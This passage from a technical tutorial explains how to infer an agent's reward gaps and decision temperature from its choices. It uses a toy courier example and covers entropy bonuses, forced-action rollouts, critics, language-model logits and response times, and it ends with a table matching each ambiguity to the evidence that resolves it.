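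The method can fail badly if training never included an entropy bonus. A busy-day courier trained to time 10 without one has log-odds of 3.95, and the same training with 0.5 points added gives 4.12. The formula then returns a temperature of 2.9 and a gap of 11.6, when the true gap is 3. The analyst should check that the log-odds level off across checkpoints before using the formula.

Some training code cancels the effect of the bonus. If the code tunes the temperature to an entropy target and the courier faces only this one choice, the temperature rises with the gap and the log-odds stay at 0.2. The engineers therefore have to freeze the temperature before adding the bonus. If they use GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, they have to freeze that divisor too.

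A bonus can also change the value of later states. Suppose half of all ring-road trips bring the courier back to the same junction, where it can earn the bonus again, and hill trips never do. The bonus then raises the ring road's value by more than 0.5, and the log-odds rise to 1.76. The formula gives a temperature of 0.32 and a gap of 0.064. Using a junction that the courier passes at most once per episode avoids this problem.

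The retrained courier is also a different agent. If retraining without any bonus moves the log-odds by 0.3 in either direction, depending on the random seed, a measured shift of 1 could come from any temperature between about 0.4 and 0.7. The engineers should therefore train several copies with the bonus and several without.

They can do without the temperature by trying several bonuses to find the one that produces an even split. On a busy day, that is a bonus of 3 on the hill, which equals the gap. This works at any temperature, and even when training is unfinished if the policy started from even odds. It requires several more training runs.

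### Forcing each action

An analyst with a simulator can estimate action values without changing the agent. In a *forced-action rollout*, the analyst saves a state, imposes one action, lets the policy make every later choice, and records what happens. Averaging over many rollouts estimates the value of that action under that policy. If the analyst knows the reward, the difference between the averages for two actions is their value gap, and dividing that gap by the log-odds of the two actions gives the temperature.

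If the analyst doesn't know the reward, the rollouts still show how the outcomes differ. The analyst can then regress the log-odds on those differences:

$$\text{log-odds} = w_m \times \text{minutes saved} + w_b \times \text{battery units saved}.$$

The ratio $w_b/w_m$ gives the value of one battery unit in minutes. On a busy day, the ring road takes 1 minute longer but saves 2 battery units, and the log-odds of choosing it are 3 at temperature 1. Suppose that at another junction, one road takes 3 minutes longer and saves 1 battery unit, with log-odds of −1 at the same temperature. The weights that fit both choices are $w_m = 1$ and $w_b = 2$, so one battery unit is worth 2 minutes. A third junction would test whether the same weights fit elsewhere.

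Rollouts matter because an action's listed figures may leave out what happens afterwards. Suppose the hill route ends beside a charger, where the courier regains one battery unit, so the value gap on a busy day falls from 3 to 1. An analyst who uses the listed figures solves $-1 + 2p = 1$ and gets a price of 1. In the rollouts, the ring road saves only one unit overall, so the correct equation is $-1 + p = 1$, which gives a price of 2.

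Most of the computation goes into rollouts. If trip times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, measuring the difference between two routes with a standard error of 0.1 minutes takes 5,000 rollouts of each. Replaying the same traffic for both routes greatly reduces this number. If the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.4 minutes, 200 pairs are enough.

Noisy rollouts also bias the regression. Suppose the true time differences vary across junctions with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 minute. If the battery measurements are exact and unrelated to the time differences, the estimated weight on minutes shrinks to 80% of its true value, and the estimated exchange rate between battery and time is 2.5.

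If an agent's values include future entropy, the analyst can also record that entropy. Subtracting the difference in later entropy from the log-odds leaves the reward gap divided by the temperature. At the depot exits, the log-odds in favour of the ten lanes were $\ln 10$. Later entropy is also $\ln 10$ higher for the ten lanes, so the result is zero and the exits have equal reward.

A forced action can take the agent somewhere it never learned to handle. A courier that has avoided the hill since early in training may take wrong turns there and lose 4 minutes, so the measured gap is 7 minutes instead of 3. The rollouts correctly show what this courier would do on the hill, but its log-odds depend on what it learned to expect there.

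### Comparing the policy with its critic

Many training methods also learn a *critic*, a network that estimates values and guides policy updates. DQN has no separate policy network, so its value estimates play this role. The analyst can plot the critic's gap against the policy's log-odds for many states. For a converged softmax policy, the plotted states should lie on a line through zero whose slope, in points per unit of log-odds, is the temperature.

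A critic is most useful when the policy no longer reflects the size of the value gaps between actions. Comparing the minute and battery junctions gave an exchange rate between minutes and battery of 1 for the epsilon-greedy courier and 1.14 for the partly trained one at time 100. The ratio of an accurate critic's gaps would be 2 for both couriers.

PPO's critic usually estimates only the value of each state, $V$, so the analyst needs the reward to calculate an action's value, $r + \gamma V(s')$. If action values are also available, the analyst can calculate the immediate reward as $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers rewards this way. It fixes the unknown offset in the values with an absorbing state, where nothing further happens and the value is zero.

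Agreement between the critic and the policy is only weak evidence that the inferred values are correct, because soft actor-critic trains the policy to match the critic. Suppose the critic overrates the hill by 1 point on busy days. The critic's gap is then 2, the policy's log-odds at temperature 1 are also 2, and both imply a price of 1.5. Forced-action rollouts would reveal the error, because the gap measured from them would be 3.

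Critics also tend to be least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes, since they were trained on few results from those actions. DQN adds another bias because it values a state by the highest of several uncertain estimates. If ten equally good lanes have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest estimate is too high by 0.77 on average. The exit towards the lanes then looks better than an equally good exit to a single tunnel, even though the agent received no entropy bonus.

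### Reading values from a language model's logits

A language model has no separate critic after ordinary training, but several recent papers treat its logits as action values. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest argument in *Generalist Reward Models*. Training on text chooses the logits whose softmax makes that text most likely, just as one form of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the action values whose softmax makes an expert's actions most likely. These are the same problem if the tokens are the actions and the writers are the experts, so the logits are a valid solution. The implied reward for a token, which they call the *endogenous reward*, is its logit minus the soft value of the text that follows.

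Adding up these rewards over a whole response cancels the soft values in between, which leaves

$$R(\text{response}) = \tau \ln \pi(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt}).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the difference in reward between two responses is the temperature multiplied by their log-odds. If a dispatcher answers "ring road" or "hill", the method gives the log-odds the analyst already had, multiplied by an unknown temperature. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) leaves the temperature out of the formula, which sets it to 1.

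Rewards for individual tokens are even less certain. Adding 10 to every logit at one point in the text leaves all the probabilities unchanged but moves reward from one token to another. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) calls a language model an optimal soft value function only "under some reward". *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that, for softmax policies in general, the log-probabilities are themselves a reward that fits the policy.

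Li and colleagues accept that this ambiguity rules out any claim about the absolute error of their rewards, so they bound the error in the preferences between two responses instead. The bound is $\tau H\epsilon/2$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, $H$ is the number of tokens, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. At temperature 1 and 100 tokens, an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 makes the bound 1, which does not restrict the error.

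Their tests show that the rewards are useful for ranking text. On RM-Bench, where a reward model picks the better of two responses and guessing would score 50%, the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were right 70.2% of the time on average. The best of four specially trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best alternative that needed no training scored 64.6%. Accuracy for the Qwen logits varied widely by subject, with 91.2% on safety but 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. The trained models also did poorly on mathematics and code, reaching at most 62.1% and 59.4%.

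Another test tailored the system prompt to each of four fields, such as academic writing or entertainment. Each version was most accurate on its own field, and the version for literature and art picked the preferred academic response only 32% of the time. Li and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, but it also means that values inferred under one prompt may not hold under another.

Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward to train a mathematics model, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. This is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that the logits contain the model's values. The reward of a response is its log-probability plus a constant, so the training favours responses that were already likely, and some of the improvement may come from reduced randomness. They describe all these results as initial.

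The theory also assumes that the writers followed a softmax policy for the reward in question, but a phrase can be likely because it is common, whatever the writer wanted. An analyst can check for this much as with option order, by keeping the route names and swapping their times and battery figures. If the log-odds for "ring road" go from 4 to −2, the value gap is 3 and the bias towards the name is 1.

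*ShiQ* (2025) designs a training loss that is smallest when the logits satisfy a regularized Bellman equation for a stated reward. If training succeeds, the logits are, by design, action values for that reward.

Some researchers look for values in a model's activations instead. *The Value Axis* (2026) finds a direction in Qwen3-8B that separates text before and after the model satisfies some criterion. On 25 criteria not used to find the direction, its AUROC was above 0.95. (This is the chance that a random example from one group scores above a random example from the other, so guessing would give 0.5.) Unlike the endogenous reward, the score along this direction isn't a rearrangement of the answer's log-odds. But a direction can separate better from worse even if equal steps along it aren't equal amounts of value, so the analyst would have to calibrate it on choices with known differences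 in value.

A model may also fail to act on information it contains. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a grid world where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway.

They also fitted state values to the model's moves, using its activations and a softmax with an inverse temperature of 1. The fitted values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves with activations from before the model's reasoning and 45.2% with activations from after it. Guessing among four moves would give 25%. By these values, the expected loss from not taking the best move fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. But both fits fixed the temperature at 1, so the two losses are in the same units only if reasoning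 left the model's actual temperature unchanged.

### Changing the environment

An action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of where it leads, and these can't be distinguished from a policy in one environment. Cao and colleagues prove this for entropy-regularized agents by showing that, for any value function, exactly one reward produces both that value function and the observed policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one unknown for each state, which matches the freedom to choose the value function.

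Suppose the courier can deliver directly or stop at a hub on the way. Stopping changes its reward by $x$ immediately and by $y$ one step later. At temperature 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the log-odds of stopping are $x + 0.9y$. If these log-odds are 0.8, the courier might gain 0.8 immediately and nothing later, or lose 1 immediately and gain 2 later.

A second courier with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.6 distinguishes the two explanations. Under the first, its log-odds are also 0.8, and under the second they are $-1 + 1.2 = 0.2$. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or sufficiently different transitions between states, are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the two problems are *value-distinguishing*. This means that if adjustments to the two agents' value functions change the implied reward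 identically in both problems, at least one of the adjustments must be the same in every state.

Two discount factors don't guarantee this. If no road leads back to the depot, adding 5 points to both of the courier's options there changes neither agent's behaviour, so any amount shared by both options remains unknown. That amount doesn't affect the comparison between them, but it would matter if someone built a road back.

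These results assume that the analyst knows the temperature. If both couriers have a temperature of 0.5, their log-odds are 1.6 and 0.4, and an analyst who assumes 1 infers −2 and 4 instead of −1 and 2, though the ratio is still correct. If only the second courier has a temperature of 0.5, the log-odds are 0.8 and 0.4, and the analyst infers −0.4 and 1.33, so the ratio is wrong too. Changing the environment therefore separates immediate from later reward but doesn't replace a calibrated bonus.

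The two environments must also differ enough. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the answer depends on how well conditioned the equations are. If each courier's log-odds have a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the later reward is about 0.5 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.6, but about 14 when they are 0.95 and 0.94.

A trained agent normally needs a new training run for a new environment, because a fixed policy doesn't become optimal after a change such as a road closure. The extra run also tests the analyst's assumptions. If no single reward fits both policies, either the agents had different rewards or the analyst's model of how they choose is wrong.

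A deadline can make retraining unnecessary. Cao and colleagues show that one agent's behaviour over a finite horizon can identify a reward that doesn't change over time. This holds if the agent knows how much time is left, its actions give it sufficiently varied paths through the states, and the analyst knows the reward at the end. With one move left, the courier ignores what would happen after the hub, and its log-odds of stopping are −1. With two moves left, the log-odds are 0.8, which gives a later reward of 2.

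### Using response times

The methods so far mostly assume a softmax policy or some other known form of noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that decision times can replace that assumption. In its model, the realised value difference in each decision equals the true gap plus noise that averages zero. The person chooses the option this difference favours, and decides faster when the difference is larger. The noise can have almost any shape, and the analyst needn't know the exact relation between difference and time.

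Let $p$ be the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of the $x$ and $y$ choices that take no longer than $t$. The choices reveal that $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

In other words, $x$ must have been chosen at least as often as $y$ within any time limit the analyst picks. Suppose a person chooses $x$ 60 times and $y$ 40 times. If $x$ leads 20 to 10 after one second, 45 to 30 after two, and never falls behind, the condition holds. If $y$ leads 15 to 10 after one second, the condition fails, and the analyst can't conclude anything from the 60/40 split without assuming more about the noise.

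The proof relies on fast choices corresponding to large differences. If $x$ is ahead at every time limit, then for every size $v$, differences larger than $v$ favour $x$ at least as often as $y$. The average of the realised difference $D$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(D > v) - P(D < -v)\big]\,dv,$$

and every part of this integral is zero or positive, so the true gap is too.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which the majority choice is misleading. A person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. They take the sure payment 60% of the time, although the lottery's average utility is higher by about 0.05. They sometimes favour the lottery by a wide margin, so the fastest choices are all for the lottery. The condition therefore fails for the sure payment, which prevents the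 wrong conclusion that the person prefers it. The condition can't show that they prefer the lottery either, because it requires the preferred option to have at least half of all choices at the longest time limit, and the lottery has only 40%.

The condition also applies to even splits. If a person chooses each option half the time and response times for the two options have the same distribution, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this *revealed indifference*. If $y$ choices are systematically slower, the person strictly prefers $x$ on average despite the 50/50 split.

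If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank value gaps by size. The noisy value difference is then as likely to exceed twice the gap as to fall below zero. If $p$ is the probability of choosing $x$, the time by which a share $(1-p)/p$ of the $x$ choices have occurred therefore corresponds to a difference of twice the gap. A shorter time means a larger gap, provided that difference and time are related in the same way in both comparisons. Fast habits or impulses would break this relation.

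Most artificial agents have no counterpart to response time. A policy network takes as long to compute and sample an action when the decision is close as when it is easy. If the randomness comes from hidden inputs, an analyst with access to the network can record the log-odds on every trip, which is more informative than timing. For the courier with fragile parcels, the log-odds of 3 and −3 average zero, which matches revealed indifference, but each reading shows a firm preference.

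Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, offer a closer analogy. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compares the number of reasoning tokens, as a measure of effort, with human response times. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison but first removes the effect of prompt length, which correlated with human response times at 0.669. For GPT-OSS-120B, the relation remained highly significant. Both papers concern task difficulty, which isn't the same as the closeness of two values.

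Two further problems make the number of tokens hard to interpret. Users can often set a model's reasoning effort or maximum length, as *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes, so the token count partly reflects those settings. Models also keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning.

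The number of tokens before that point may be a better measure. An analyst would first have to confirm, on choices with known gaps in value, that the model settles sooner when the gap is larger. If it doesn't, the condition on response times is not evidence about the model's values.

Response times are easier to use when the choices come from people who label training data. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a signal of how strongly someone prefers one response over another, and describes a common model in which evidence builds up at a rate of $\beta(u_a - u_b)$. The unknown factor $\beta$ plays the same role as an inverse temperature, so finding the size of the preference again requires a scale from another source.

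### Matching the evidence to the ambiguity

| What remains unclear | Cheapest evidence that resolves it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The price, when an unknown temperature is the same everywhere | A second comparison with a different mix of minutes and battery units | A converged softmax policy |
| The size of a gap, when the temperature is unknown | The temperature in the training log or, failing that, the critic's gap; a calibrated bonus if neither is available | An accurate critic, or two converged training runs |
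| The size of a gap under epsilon-greedy choice or after unfinished training | The critic's value estimates | Enough experience of both actions |
| Whether the critic and the policy share an error | Forced-action rollouts with the same traffic for both routes | A simulator and a known reward |
| Whether log-odds reflect reward or later entropy | The policy's entropy, recorded along those rollouts | Access to the policy's probabilities |
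| Whether an action pays immediately or later | Choices at two known distances from a deadline; otherwise retraining with another discount factor | An agent that takes account of the time left, or the same reward and temperature in both runs |
| Whether a language model favours an outcome or the words that describe it | Exchanging the outcomes between the two descriptions | A lean that stays the same after the exchange |
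| Whether an even split hides firm preferences that cancel out | Log-odds recorded on every trip | Access to the network and its inputs |
| Which option a person prefers, when the noise may be lopsided | Response times | Faster decisions when the difference is larger |
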